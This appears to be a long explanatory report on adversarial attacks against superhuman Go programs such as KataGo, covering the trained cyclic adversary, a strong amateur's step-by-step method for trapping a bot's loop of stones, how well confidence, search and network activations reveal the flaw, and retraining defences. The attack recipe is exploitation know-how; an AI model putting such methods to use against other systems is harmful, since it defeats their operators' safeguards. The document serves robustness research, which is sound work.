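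Wu already knew that cyclic groups caused problems. In *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu recalls testing ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero on such positions a couple of years earlier and finding that the programs often misjudged them. The positions seemed too rare to matter. Wu estimates that large cyclic groups that are not already safe for other reasons arise in fewer than 0.1% of normal games. Wang and colleagues did not know of the weakness until their adversary found it, and nobody had known that an opponent could produce these positions in game after game.

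### One game, move by move

The expert's analysis of one game shows how the adversary does this. The fixed KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move, and the adversary played White.

The adversary played poorly from the start. Before move 10, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90%, and a strong human playing Black would also have had a large advantage.

On move 20, the adversary began building a small square group of four stones in the top left. The group was dead by normal standards. Elsewhere, the adversary played mostly on the second and third lines from the edge, which left the centre to KataGo. The expert suspects that this helps the adversary later, because KataGo is so strong in the centre that it can ignore many moves there.

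On move 74 the adversary began to use its supposedly dead stones as part of an encirclement. Over more than 100 moves, it led KataGo to form a loop around these stones while slowly surrounding the loop from the outside, which left KataGo plenty of time to respond.

KataGo had its last chance to save the loop on move 189, when a simple move would have rescued it and won the game by a huge margin. The expert judged that any human at KataGo's usual level would have found the move easily, and that someone with only a few months' experience might have found it too. KataGo played elsewhere, and the loop could no longer escape. The game went on for another 109 moves, but KataGo could not recover.

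The expert also examined ten games that the adversary lost. In every one, it had created a loop or a loop with one stone missing. In four of them, it could have captured the loop immediately or on its next turn, but it played elsewhere and let KataGo escape. Part of the reason is that variant S predicts KataGo's moves as if KataGo were playing without search. If that weaker KataGo would not defend, variant S predicts that it can still capture the loop later.

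In the other six games, KataGo broke out of the encirclement. It may have detected the danger, but its moves were also typical of a player who is far ahead and playing safe.

### What the attack cost

Training the cyclic adversary took 2,223 V100 GPU-days, equivalent to running one V100 for about six years. Wang and colleagues estimated that training KataGo took 15,881 GPU-days, so the adversary used 14% as much compute. Tseng and colleagues later raised the KataGo estimate to 21,681 GPU-days, which lowers the figure to about 10%.

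Most of the adversary's strength came in the first half of this training:

| GPU-days of training | Share of KataGo's cost (first estimate) | Win rate against fixed KataGo at 4,096 visits |
|---|---|---|
| 750 | 4.7% | 64.6% |
| 1,206 | 7.6% | 94% |
| 2,223 | 14.0% | 95.7% |

Training the adversary took a lot of compute, mainly because KataGo had to search during the training games. The adversary played about a million games, less than 2% as many as KataGo had played in its own training. But in the last stages of the curriculum, every KataGo move required tens of thousands of search visits. An attacker who only wanted to beat KataGo at ordinary settings could have stopped training much earlier.

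### Why the adversary is not simply a better player

The adversaries lose to people whom KataGo would easily beat. One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 points as Black and 65.5 as White. The novice also beat the pass adversary by 314.5 and 253.5 points, according to *Human games*, another page of the project's website. A Go board has 361 points, so the pass adversary's defeats were close to total. The cyclic adversary's 17-kyu rank on the public server fits these results.

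In these games, the adversary's search used KataGo's network to predict its human opponents' moves, which put it at some disadvantage. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of human play would have helped much, because the adversary struggles even against some other versions of KataGo.

The adversary also gains less from search than an ordinary Go program does. Against KataGo at 4,096 visits, it did best with 128 to 600 visits of its own. More visits did not help and may have made it weaker.

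Predicting KataGo more accurately seems to help the adversary. In the 50 games against KataGo at one million visits, the adversary lost nine, and in five of those it had reached a winning position before making a mistake. Wang and colleagues tried variant R on these five positions. It found the correct move in all of them, though it needed between 10 and 100,000 visits of simulated KataGo search. Winning all five games would have raised the adversary's score from 41 wins to 46.

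The adversary plays very badly by normal standards, so Wang and colleagues used four simple scripts to test whether any sufficiently strange opponent could beat KataGo. One played random legal moves, one played random moves as close to the edge as possible, one filled the board in a spiral, and one mirrored KataGo's moves.

The scripts had some success against the original KataGo without search. The edge script won 45% of its games as White, and an older KataGo network lost every game to both the edge and random scripts. Most of the scripts' wins depended on White's komi, and none of the scripts did well once KataGo had at least four visits. Against the fixed 2022 network, only the mirror script won any games, and it did so very rarely. Strange moves alone are therefore not enough, and the cyclic adversary had to learn a fairly sophisticated strategy.

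The adversary wins only on boards of at least 12 by 12, where it has room to set up a loop. It also does worse against a small, early KataGo network than against the far stronger 2022 network without search. According to the expert, the early network, like many human beginners, makes many unnecessary defensive moves, and some of them happen to save the group.

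## Games by human players and tests on other Go programs

The trained adversary does badly against some versions of KataGo, so its wins could have come from quirks of one network, such as specific arrangements of stones that the network evaluates wrongly. In that case, a person who copied the general strategy but not the exact moves would fail. Kellin Pelrine, who had questioned the pass attack before joining the research team, tested this by studying the cyclic adversary's game records and then playing the attack himself, with no computer help during the games.

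### Pelrine's games

Pelrine is a strong amateur. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a LessWrong post from February 2023, puts him at 6 dan and compares that rank to an international master in chess. He is well below the level of a top professional, and even top professionals normally can't beat the programs he played.

Most of the games were against JBXKata005, a customised version of KataGo that someone outside the research team ran on the KGS server. It ranked 9 dan there and was the strongest bot available at the time.

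| Opponent | Conditions | Pelrine's result |
|---|---|---|
| JBXKata005 | no handicap | 14 wins in 15 games |
| JBXKata005 | bot starts with 3, 5 or 9 extra stones | won at every handicap |
| KataGo | 100,000 visits per move | won |
| Leela Zero | 4,096 visits per move | 6 wins in 9 games |
| Leela Zero | 100,000 visits per move | won |

The attack also worked in the one game Pelrine lost to JBXKata005. According to *Human games*, he captured the cyclic group, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. The KataGo network he beat at 100,000 visits was one that David Wu had recently trained for a tournament. It was probably at least as strong as the 2022 network, and the adversary had never trained against it.

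Fifteen games are too few to estimate Pelrine's win rate precisely. His true rate could be anywhere from about 68% to nearly 100%, and his rate against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits could be anywhere from 30% to 93%. The wins at 100,000 visits are single examples. But winning 14 of the 15 games is enough to show that he did not win by luck. A player with an even chance in each game would do that well only about once in 2,000 attempts, and an amateur playing normally against such a bot would have a much lower chance.

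Pelrine was also an author of the paper, so he had a stake in the outcome, and he had practiced the attack far more than anyone else. His results therefore don't show how often a typical strong amateur would succeed. They are still good evidence that the weakness is real, because he had no control over how JBXKata005 played and the researchers published the games.

### How a person carries out the attack

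Wang and colleagues describe Pelrine's method in three stages, and the LessWrong post gives a similar recipe.

The attacker first places a small group of stones where the program will surround it. The post recommends a group with barely enough room to live, though dead stones in the program's territory can also work. As the program surrounds the group, its own stones start to form a loop. By move 95 of the game against KataGo at 100,000 visits, Pelrine had arranged the position so that completing the loop was KataGo's best move.

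The attacker then surrounds the loop from the outside. This outer ring can be loose, as long as it keeps the loop from connecting to the program's other stones.

In the last stage, the attacker fills the loop's liberties. According to the post, the attacker may seem certain to lose this race to capture, but the program tends to make small, non-urgent moves elsewhere instead of defending. The attacker must still answer some of its moves and, throughout the game, hold enough of the remaining board for the capture to decide the result.

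The stages came at similar points in the four games that Wang and colleagues illustrate:

| Move at which | KataGo, 100,000 visits | Leela Zero, 100,000 visits | JBXKata005, no handicap | JBXKata005, nine stones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the inner group or the loop's outline took shape | 36 | 61 | 41 | 38 |
| Pelrine had surrounded the loop | 122 | 156 | 133 | 141 |
| the program resigned | 210 | 199 | 237 | 227 |

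In the game without a handicap, JBXKata005's loop still had several liberties at move 189 but could no longer escape. The bot played on for nearly 50 more moves before it resigned.

Some of Pelrine's moves would have been poor against an opponent that understood the danger. At move 95 against Leela Zero, he passed up a safe connecting move to try to complete the encirclement. Leela Zero could still have saved its loop at move 156 by capturing one of the surrounding groups. In the nine-stone game, the outer ring had so many gaps that the bot could easily have made its group live or captured important stones.

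Carrying out the attack takes much more skill than defending against it. A near-beginner might find the move that saves the loop, but an attacker has to steer a very strong program into position while keeping the rest of the game close enough to win. According to the post, readers who wonder how they could beat the AI "personally probably can't."

### The trained adversary against other programs

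Wang and colleagues also ran their trained adversary against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo without further training. Leela Zero used up to 40,000 visits per move and ELF OpenGo 80,000. At these settings, both programs won most of their games against the 2022 KataGo network at 128 visits, a level Wang and colleagues put at roughly the limit of human strength.

The adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). With so few wins, the true rates could be about 3% to 12% for Leela Zero and 1% to 8% for ELF OpenGo, so the difference between the two programs may be due to chance.

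These rates are low, but a 17-kyu player should practically never beat either program. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) estimates that even the world's best players would struggle to win 1% of games against them. Tony Wang also wrote, in a reply to the LessWrong post, that a player who won 3.5% of games against the top-ranked human would have an Elo rating of about 3,245, enough for the world's top 250. He added that the adversary won through the cyclic attack, not by random accident.

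The adversary was also at a disadvantage because its search still used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves, so it kept planning for replies that Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo did not make. Wu argued in the same discussion that the rates were low mostly because the adversary had trained only against KataGo, and that an adversary trained against either of the other programs would probably beat that program consistently.

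Pelrine's games support Wu's explanation. He won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits and also beat it at 100,000 visits, more than it used against the adversary. A person can adapt the plan when an opponent makes an unexpected move, whereas much of what the adversary learned was specific to KataGo. The adversary's 6% win rate against Leela Zero is therefore a poor measure of how vulnerable Leela Zero is.

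Training the adversary required gray-box access to KataGo, but Pelrine needed only some game records to learn an attack that also worked on other programs. An attacker could therefore develop an attack on an open program and use it against a similar closed one.

### Wins by other players

Other people were experimenting with the attack before the press reported Pelrine's games. After Wang and colleagues published the cyclic adversary's first results in December 2022, users of the Online Go Server forum worked out the idea from the sample games. In the thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, one user posted short instructions for surrounding a circular group from the inside and the outside. Another got a KataGo bot to give up a large group but still lost because they had neglected the rest of the board. A third beat a KataGo bot that used 50 playouts (roughly, visits) per move. This is probably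 the win that a commenter in RobertJasiek's forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* attributes to a 5-kyu player, who would be about ten grades weaker than Pelrine. The win is less significant than Pelrine's because KataGo is thought to need 64 to 128 visits to surpass the best humans.

People later beat stronger programs. Wang and colleagues report that others have reproduced the human attack against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai and the Chinese program FineArt. A user of the Chinese video site Bilibili also appears to have beaten several versions of KataGo that started with nine extra stones. In *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, a user reported that players on the Fox server seemed to have adopted the strategy.

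*Vision transformer*, a later page on the researchers' website, adds Golaxy, another strong Chinese program, to the list of vulnerable systems. In February 2023, Tony Wang had described weaker evidence, a video in which Golaxy and FineArt misjudged prepared positions with cyclic groups. He noted that a program that misjudges a prepared position might still avoid reaching one like it in a real game.

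The reports from other players rarely include the number of failed attempts, so they don't provide success rates. But they show that the attack works for people who had no part in the research, and against programs from several developers. These programs all use convolutional networks and learned in broadly the same way as AlphaZero, so they are not independent tests of AI in general, and the wins alone can't separate the effect of the network design from that of the training.

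These wins date from late 2022 and the first half of 2023, so they are weak evidence about whether people can still beat current programs this way. KataGo's developers had already begun adding cyclic positions to its training. In early 2023, Wu wrote in the thread started by RobertJasiek that the newest network was much better at positions a few moves before the capture. He thought it was "probably still quite exploitable" by a player who made the loop's capture inevitable much earlier.

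### What users and developers knew before 2022

Players had found other weaknesses in Go programs without using a trained adversary. The best known is misjudging ladders, which beginners learn early. Many programs do this, sometimes even with thousands of visits per move. In a ladder, one player repeatedly threatens to capture a group, and each time the other has only one move that prevents it. The stones run diagonally across the board until they reach the edge and are captured, or meet friendly stones and escape. The outcome can depend on a single stone dozens of moves away.

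KataGo's developers wrote a separate algorithm that works out ladders and passes the result to the network. The network's input also includes liberty counts, which help with very large groups that programs sometimes failed to recognise as one or two moves from capture. For other gaps, such as the Flying Dagger opening, the developers relied on extra training positions.

Users helped find such gaps. According to *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, most of the positions that Wu added by hand came from professional games in which a human had found a better move than KataGo's analysis did. This is a sensible way to improve a program that people use to study real games, but it only finds weaknesses that appear in those games.

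Large cyclic groups rarely come up in play. At the rate Wu estimates, someone who reviewed one game a day with KataGo would wait more than two and a half years, on average, to see one whose safety was in doubt. Wu says a notable case turns up in top professional play only every few years and usually makes news among Go commentators. One forum user had relied on a small KataGo network since February 2020 without encountering a situation like those in the attack.

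Even so, Wu's tests had already shown that programs misjudge these groups. He dates the discovery to "like 2020 or 2021" and thinks he also tested a program called MiniGo, which made the same errors. In an *Ars Technica* article about Go, he connects the problem with two-headed dragons, an old term for groups that survive because they form a loop. An enclosed point that would normally be a false eye, which can't keep a group alive, can become a real eye when the stones beside it connect around the loop. Wu recalled these tests after the attack, but his account is plausible because a program's evaluation of a prepared position is easy to check.

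The error was rare as long as nobody was trying to cause it, so users and developers reasonably treated it that way. They therefore had no warning of the attack from KataGo's long record of public use.

Gleave and colleagues suggest that the pass attack may have gone undiscovered for years because it doesn't work under human scoring. If it had won games for human players, they might have found it much earlier.

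People can also find blind spots by building positions by hand, although this doesn't necessarily produce an attack. Wang and colleagues publish a position that Black can always win by following a simple rule. If White plays between two of Black's separate groups, Black connects them, and otherwise Black connects any two of its separate groups. When KataGo plays both sides, it loses as Black 40% of the time. The position is very unlike anything in normal play, and KataGo might never let an opponent reach it.

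### The dispute over the word "superhuman"

The wider public learned of Pelrine's games in February 2023 from the Financial Times' *Man beats machine at Go in human victory over AI* (2023). The article presented the result as a surprise reversal of AlphaGo's 2016 victory over the champion Lee Sedol and attributed it to a "previously unknown flaw". Wu's account shows that this was only partly right. The article also linked the weakness to most widely used AI systems, including ChatGPT, but games between people and Go programs cannot establish that link.

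Some of the coverage was unclear about what had happened. RobertJasiek complained that the Financial Times article did not make clear which program had lost. PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI* named KataGo as the loser of 14 games out of 15, without distinguishing Wu's program from the customised version on KGS. It also joked that humans might win by following a machine's orders closely, but Pelrine had learned a general plan and chose every move himself.

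Stuart Russell, one of the paper's authors, told the Financial Times that people had been far too quick to credit machines with superhuman intelligence. The LessWrong post went further, arguing in its title that there are probably no superhuman Go AIs because strong human players can beat the strongest ones. The author changed the original title, which had called Go "un-solved", after several readers objected. Go had never been solved, since nobody has worked out the result of perfect play.

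One commenter questioned whether Pelrine had really beaten the machine, arguing that the credit belonged largely to the adversary, which had been trained with around a tenth of the computing used for KataGo. The author compared this to a chess player using a computer to find a flaw in one of Magnus Carlsen's openings. If the player then won by exploiting it, people would still say that the player had won. The commenter replied that the case would be much less clear if the preparation involved millions of practice games against a perfect simulation of Carlsen.

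The author answered that nobody can memorise millions of games. The player has to reduce them to an idea and apply it in new positions, as people do with any lesson from a coach. The author also pointed out that exploiting a pattern in Carlsen's play would probably take another elite player, whereas the cyclic adversary beats KataGo while playing like a novice.

The commenter had also suggested that the problem might be specific to KataGo, but withdrew the suggestion after Tony Wang described the results against other programs. Another reader saw the episode as good news because researchers had used AI to find a weakness that developers could now remove.

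Much of the remaining disagreement is about what "superhuman" means. Wang and colleagues originally titled their paper *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* and later changed "Professional-Level" to "Superhuman". They call a program superhuman if its estimated rating is above that of the best human, a measure of average-case performance. The post's author cared about whether any human could win a match. KataGo at 100,000 visits was superhuman in the first sense but not the second. It was also not human-robust, a term for programs that never make a decisive mistake that a person of ordinary skill would have avoided. One commenter combined the two views by calling KataGo "strongly superhuman unless exploited by someone who knows its weakness".

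## What KataGo's confidence, search and network activity show

An overseer who had never heard of the cyclic attack might still have caught it if KataGo's outputs had changed when a game was going wrong. KataGo estimates its chance of winning at every move. Anyone can also give it more time to search and, because its weights are public, inspect the activity inside its network. Wang and colleagues looked for signs of trouble in all three.

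### Confidence

During a typical loss to the cyclic adversary, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate then collapsed, often one move before the adversary captured the loop and several moves after KataGo's last chance to save it.

Wang and colleagues scored these estimates with cross-entropy loss, a standard measure that penalizes a forecast by −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the actual result. A 99% forecast of a win receives a penalty of about 0.01 if the player wins and 4.6 if the player loses. In games that KataGo lost while using 4,096 visits per move, its average penalty stayed above the self-play level until about 40 to 50 moves before the end. This is consistent with its confidence collapsing just before the capture, because these games can continue for dozens of moves afterwards.

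In some games KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning swung wildly before it settled. In one randomly chosen game, it reversed suddenly several times between moves 248 and 272, during a ko fight. The adversary's estimate changed much more slowly and was less confident. Such swings could serve as a warning, but they come late, and ko fights can also cause them in ordinary games.

KataGo's errors were even larger in the pass games, where it predicted a huge win just before a heavy loss. After its final move, its estimated chance of winning was above 99.5% in every sampled game, but it lost almost all of them. Near the end of the same games, the adversary's value head had a mean squared error of 3.18, compared with 49,742 for KataGo's. These correspond to typical errors of about 2 and 223 points. The adversary's value head also predicted the adversary's win rate to be 98.6%, close to the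 actual rate of 98.8%.

Wang and colleagues conclude that a neural network can judge these positions correctly. The adversary's network is far smaller than KataGo's, but it had trained on tens of thousands of games of this kind, while KataGo had seen hardly any. A second network that disagreed with KataGo's by more than 200 points would have been an excellent warning, but this one existed only because somebody had already built the attack.

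KataGo's confidence didn't warn of these losses because the value head learned from self-play games. An estimate of 99% means roughly that positions the network treats as similar nearly always ended in a win in those games. If the network can't distinguish a loop of stones that can't be saved from a safe group, it gives both the same estimate. According to Wu, KataGo's network also estimates the likely error in its own score prediction. It learns that estimate from the same games, so there is little reason to trust it more than the win estimate in positions that self-play rarely reaches.

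### What more search could and could not find

The adversary wins less often when KataGo searches more, but that alone doesn't prove that search improves KataGo's judgment of loops. The adversary predicts KataGo's moves less accurately when KataGo searches deeply, and it was trained less against deep search. KataGo may also form fewer loops when it searches more, for reasons unrelated to how well it judges them.

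To separate these effects, Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits per move. Their Go expert chose games where good and bad moves had clearly different results, and found the last position in each from which KataGo could still have won. They then gave KataGo more visits and recorded which move it ranked first. An inconclusive move only postpones the decision.

| Visits | Correct move | Inconclusive move | Losing move |
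|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 1 | 1 |

More search improves KataGo's judgment, but not steadily. In one position KataGo found the right move at 50,000 visits, switched to an inconclusive one at 100,000 and returned to the right one at 250,000. The sample is small, and the games came from an earlier version of the adversary that had trained against KataGo searching with at most 256 visits.

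The final adversary had trained against KataGo using up to 131,072 visits, and its traps were harder to see. Wang and colleagues measured this with moves-to-capture, the number of moves between KataGo's last chance to win and the capture of the loop. They assumed that the adversary captures as fast as possible, but included any delaying moves that KataGo played. The mean was 6.36 moves in 25 games that the earlier adversary won against the weaker-search KataGo, and 8.36 moves in 25 games that the final adversary won against KataGo at ten million visits. A difference this large would arise by chance about 1.4% of the time.

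Two extra moves can make a trap much harder for a search to find. Suppose that at every move, a tenth of the remaining visits continue along the line of play that leads to the capture. Out of 1,600 visits, one or two get three moves deep and practically none get six moves deep. Out of ten million, about ten get six moves deep, but an average of only 0.1 get eight moves deep. Each extra move multiplies the visits needed to find the trap by ten, so two extra moves cancel a hundredfold increase in search. A real search shifts its visits as it gathers results, so the ratio is not fixed, but the number of visits needed still rises steeply with depth.

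Part of the difference in moves-to-capture may come from selection, since a KataGo that searches deeply will escape the shallow traps and lose only to the deep ones. Wang and colleagues argue that this effect can't be substantial because the adversary still won about three quarters of its games at ten million visits. The effect could be larger than they suggest. Six of the 25 games against the weaker-search KataGo had a moves-to-capture of only three, and that is roughly the share of games the adversary lost at ten million visits. Without those six, the mean would be 7.4, about halfway to 8.36.

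The six short traps were easier for search to solve. KataGo solved none at 5,000 visits, two at 50,000 and five at 500,000. It failed to solve the last one at one million visits but solved it at 2.5 million.

The expert's sample games from the adversary's training, five against each of four versions of KataGo at every stage, help explain why the adversary's early traps were short. Before it learned the cyclic attack, the adversary surrounded its target with kos and single stones that KataGo could capture. Its first cyclic attacks still included many of these, which often shortened the traps. Attacks on KataGo at 4,096 visits seemed to need a moves-to-capture of at least three, which the adversary began to achieve reliably only towards the end of training.

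During training, the adversary's average losing margin against KataGo at 4,096 visits was shrinking before its win rate rose sharply. Someone who counted only wins and losses would have thought KataGo safe at that level for much of that time.

The hardest test used five randomly chosen games that the adversary had won against KataGo at one million visits. Wang and colleagues again found the last position in each game where KataGo could still have won, and gave it a billion visits to choose a move. It chose a losing move in all five. A billion visits is about a hundred times what programs typically use in computer tournaments, and would take more than four days per move at the speed of the ten-million-visit games. Five positions are too few to show that search of this depth never helps. Even if KataGo could solve 45% of such positions, it would still fail five in a row about one time in twenty.

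An overseer can use deeper search to help confirm that a move is a mistake. But if searches with a million and a billion visits choose the same losing move, their agreement is no evidence of safety, because both rely on the same network to evaluate positions.

### Network activity on boards with and without a loop

The network's errors might still be detectable in its internal activity. Each layer of the 2022 network produces 256 channels, and each channel is a map of the board with one number, called an activation, for every point. Wang and colleagues looked for channels that respond to loops by comparing minimal pairs, which are boards that are almost identical except that only one has a closed loop. The difference hardly affects the score and doesn't change the best moves or which groups are alive or dead. They ran the network on each board without search.

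| Source of the position | Difference between the two boards | Condition of the loop group | Difference in the key channels at layer 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built position | two neighbouring stones change colour | dead | strong |
| Game between a researcher and KataGo | one stone changes colour | dead | strong |
| Position based on one of the adversary's games | one stone moves by one point | alive | visible but fainter |
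| Control, with the loop broken on both boards | the most recent move changes | no loop | nothing unusual |

For the first two pairs, many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently. This is strong evidence that the loop itself causes the misjudgment, since the boards in each pair differed in almost nothing else.

Two or three channels at layer 26 of the network differed across the entire board, a pattern with no equivalent in earlier layers. The same channels stood out when Wang and colleagues kept the board fixed and compared the 2022 network with a later one that had trained on cyclic positions. They compared nine versions of KataGo, two of which had this extra training. All the versions were similar up to about layer 11, after which the more thoroughly retrained one began to diverge, most clearly from layers 21 and 22 onwards.

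These results don't prove that the channels at layer 26 cause the mistake. The versions start to diverge several layers earlier, and Wang and colleagues say that layer 26 may not be the root cause. The channels might also reflect the network's evaluation rather than cause the mistake. If a channel carried a general estimate of who is winning, it would change across the whole board whenever the evaluation changed, as it does when someone breaks the loop or retrains the network. The fainter difference for the living group would fit this explanation too.

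*Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), a survey, warns that researchers can often read information from a network's activations even though the network does not use it. So an overseer who watched the two or three channels might have a working loop detector without knowing why KataGo misjudges loops. The researchers also had to know that loops were the problem before they could find the channels.

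Activation patching is a more direct test. A researcher runs the network on one board, replaces some of its activations with those from a second board, and measures how far the output moves towards the second board's result. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* describes this method in a study of how Leela Zero judges ladders. The study used 50 pairs of boards, each with one board that had a stone letting the defender escape the ladder and one that didn't. Leela Zero gave the move that continues the ladder a typical probability of 39.7% without that stone and 3.4% with it.

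The study measured the effect on the logarithms of these probabilities, −0.925 and −3.375. For example, a patch that moved the first value to −2.15 would account for half the difference. One channel very early in the network was overwhelmingly important.

Applying the method to KataGo would mean copying the suspect channels from the board with a broken loop to the board with a closed one. If KataGo's evaluation then became correct, the channels would be part of the cause of the error. The test would not show how the network computes them. The ladder study used Leela Zero partly because KataGo's ready-made inputs for liberties and ladders make such questions less interesting.

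### Counting the same liberties twice

David Wu proposed an explanation of what the network gets wrong in the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. He compares a convolutional network to a game of telephone, because each step moves information about a group only from one stone to the next.

Wu suggests that the network counts a group's liberties by passing a running total along the group from stone to stone, adding each stone's own liberties. This would give the right count for a group with branches but no loops, because the total stops at the group's ends. If the stones form a loop, the total could keep going round and include the same liberties again.

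The table shows the error in a small example, where twelve stones have four liberties, one each next to stones 3, 6, 9 and 12. It gives the liberty count that has reached stone 1 after a given number of steps, first with the stones in a row and then with stone 12 connected back to stone 1.

| Steps | Row | Loop |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 12 | 4 | 8 |
| 24 | 4 | 16 |
| 36 | 4 | 24 |

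The total in the row stays at four once it gets there, but the total in the loop keeps growing after it reaches the correct value. It reaches that value after six steps, when the messages from the two directions have each covered half the loop. The 2022 network has 40 blocks of layers, most with two such steps, so messages could travel round this loop about six times.

Suppose the opponent needs four moves to capture the loop, and the opponent's surrounding stones have six liberties, so KataGo needs six moves to capture them. KataGo has to defend at once. But if it counts the loop's liberties as 24, the loop seems completely safe and a small gain elsewhere looks more valuable than defending. The same fault could affect eyes, since counting one eye twice would make a dead group look permanently safe.

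To count liberties correctly, the network would have to track which ones it had already counted. Wu compares the failure to do this to a common programming error, in which a program that explores connected points doesn't mark the ones it has visited, so it works only until it reaches a loop. The correct method takes more of the network's capacity and is harder to learn, and it would hardly ever win KataGo an extra game because large loops whose safety is in doubt are so rare. Tiny rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, cause no trouble because a few layers can cover the whole shape and such rings appear constantly.

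Neither KataGo's liberty inputs nor its whole-board pooling layers rule out this error. The inputs give liberty counts only up to three, so a miscount probably matters only while the loop has four or more. The adversary's longer traps leave time for such a miscount to matter. Wu describes the pooling layers as taking averages and maximums over all points, which does not separate one group's liberties from another's.

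### Evidence for and against the hypothesis

Wu edited positions that KataGo misjudged, cutting the loop while keeping the inner group surrounded. The misjudgment consistently disappeared, whether the loop's liberties lay outside it or between it and the inner group. This answers an objection in *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, which doubted the theory because KataGo solves simpler problems that involve liberties inside a group. Wu replied that the theory predicts KataGo will solve such problems when there is no large loop.

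The edits, like the minimal pairs, show that closing the loop triggers the error, but not that the network is counting anything twice. A network that had learned nothing useful about loops, and so treated any large, well-connected group as safe, might fail the same tests. In early 2023 Wu was more than 70% confident in the general idea that convolution and a lack of examples are responsible, but said the details might be wrong.

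Two findings suggest that double counting explains at most part of the weakness. Before it learned the cyclic attack, the adversary was already beating a version of KataGo that played without search by capturing large groups, most of which were not loops. The network therefore misjudges liberties in other situations too, although search corrects those errors more easily. Tseng and colleagues later found that a Go program built on a transformer, which is not limited to passing information between neighbours, also loses to cyclic attacks. Wu had said beforehand that he had no idea whether a transformer would do better.

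More recent explanations rely less on a specific counting error. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) attributes the failure to poor use of information from the whole board. That diagnosis is compatible with Wu's but too broad to identify a mechanism. In a 2024 discussion, *beyond the board exploring ai robustness through go*, Wu himself put more weight on the lack of data. Fights over loops differ in the size of the loop, its eyes, the state of the group inside and the liberties on every side. What KataGo learns from ordinary fights doesn't seem to carry over well enough to these. On this view, KataGo has many separate flaws, and each adversary exploits the first one or two it finds.

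Readers of the 2023 post also disagreed about what the failure implies for how machines form concepts. Its author had been certain that any strong Go program would learn what a liberty is, because it is one of the game's few basic concepts. Some AI researchers expect different learners to converge on the same natural concepts, and the author counted KataGo as evidence against this. Wu answered that two simple concepts fit the training games, the set of empty points next to a group and a running sum over its stones. They agree in nearly every position that arises in normal play, so training did very little to favor the right one. If Wu is correct, an overseer could test KataGo's understanding of liberties on thousands of ordinary positions and find no errors.

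Nobody appears to have tested the hypothesis inside a Go network, even in 2025 or 2026. A commenter on the 2023 post recalled one group that had looked at a related problem in liberty counting but made little progress. The closest recent work, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), addresses a different question in a different kind of network. It uses activation patching and similar methods to study how chess transformers represent future positions.

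Wu's account makes predictions that such methods could check. If it is right, some channels in KataGo's network should track a group's liberties, and their values should keep rising from layer to layer when the group is a loop. They should rise faster for a short loop than for a long one with the same number of liberties, because messages travel around the short loop more times in the same number of layers. If the channels instead held the right count but the evaluation was still wrong, the fault would have to lie in how later layers use that count.

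## Experiments that tried to repair the weakness

Developers can try to repair a program by training it on examples of the situations it misjudges, even if they don't know exactly how it goes wrong. KataGo's developers began doing this in December 2022, the month they learned of the cyclic attack. Tseng and colleagues later tested this defence and two of their own.

Researchers who tried to repair the weakness expected Go to be a favourable setting for this. KataGo starts far above human strength, and an attacker can only make legal moves. Playing well against attackers doesn't conflict with playing well against everyone else. The goal was also clear, because people who understand the cyclic attack can easily teach a novice to stop it.

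The goal was a program that is human-robust. Tseng and colleagues define this by imagining an observer who knows how each game will turn out and chooses when a person of ordinary skill takes over from the program. The person isn't told what will happen. If they would still consistently and deliberately get a much better result, the program is not human-robust. The word "deliberately" excludes lucky habits. For example, some beginners rush to capture stones that are already dead, which can stop an attack by accident, but they lose this protection as they improve.

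A repaired program also has to withstand adaptive attacks, which an attacker develops or retrains against the repaired version. A program that beats only the old adversary may have just learned to handle the positions that adversary usually creates.

### KataGo's training on cyclic positions

KataGo's developers started about 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions based on the cyclic adversary's strategy. The network could then learn from the results of these games which loops survive. As online players found other cyclic positions that KataGo misjudged, the developers added those too, and the share of games started this way grew to a few tenths of a percent.

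The original adversary soon stopped working. When neither network used search, it won every test game against the 2022 network but lost 1,882 of 2,000 games (94.1%) to the May 2023 network, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*. Tseng and colleagues report that the December 2023 network never lost to it.

Retrained adversaries did much better. The last column of the table compares all the computing that went into the adversary, including any earlier version it started from, with the computing that went into KataGo.

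| KataGo network | Attack | KataGo's visits | Attack's win rate | Attack's compute, as share of KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the repair | original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023 | retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| December 2023 | gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
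| May 2024 | larger cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | larger cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

Wang and colleagues produced the May 2023 attack by continuing the original adversary's training against the repaired network. Tseng and colleagues then trained that adversary for another 1,098 GPU-days against a series of KataGo networks released from August 2023 onwards. It learned a cyclic attack in which it built almost the same shape inside the loop in every game. Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo's extra training had reduced the range of cyclic positions that still fooled it, so the adversary had to be more exact.

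In February 2024, KataGo's developers added positions from this attack and from the gift attack to its training. By May, the cyclic attack's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. The gift attack, which had won 91% of games at 512 visits, won none of 200.

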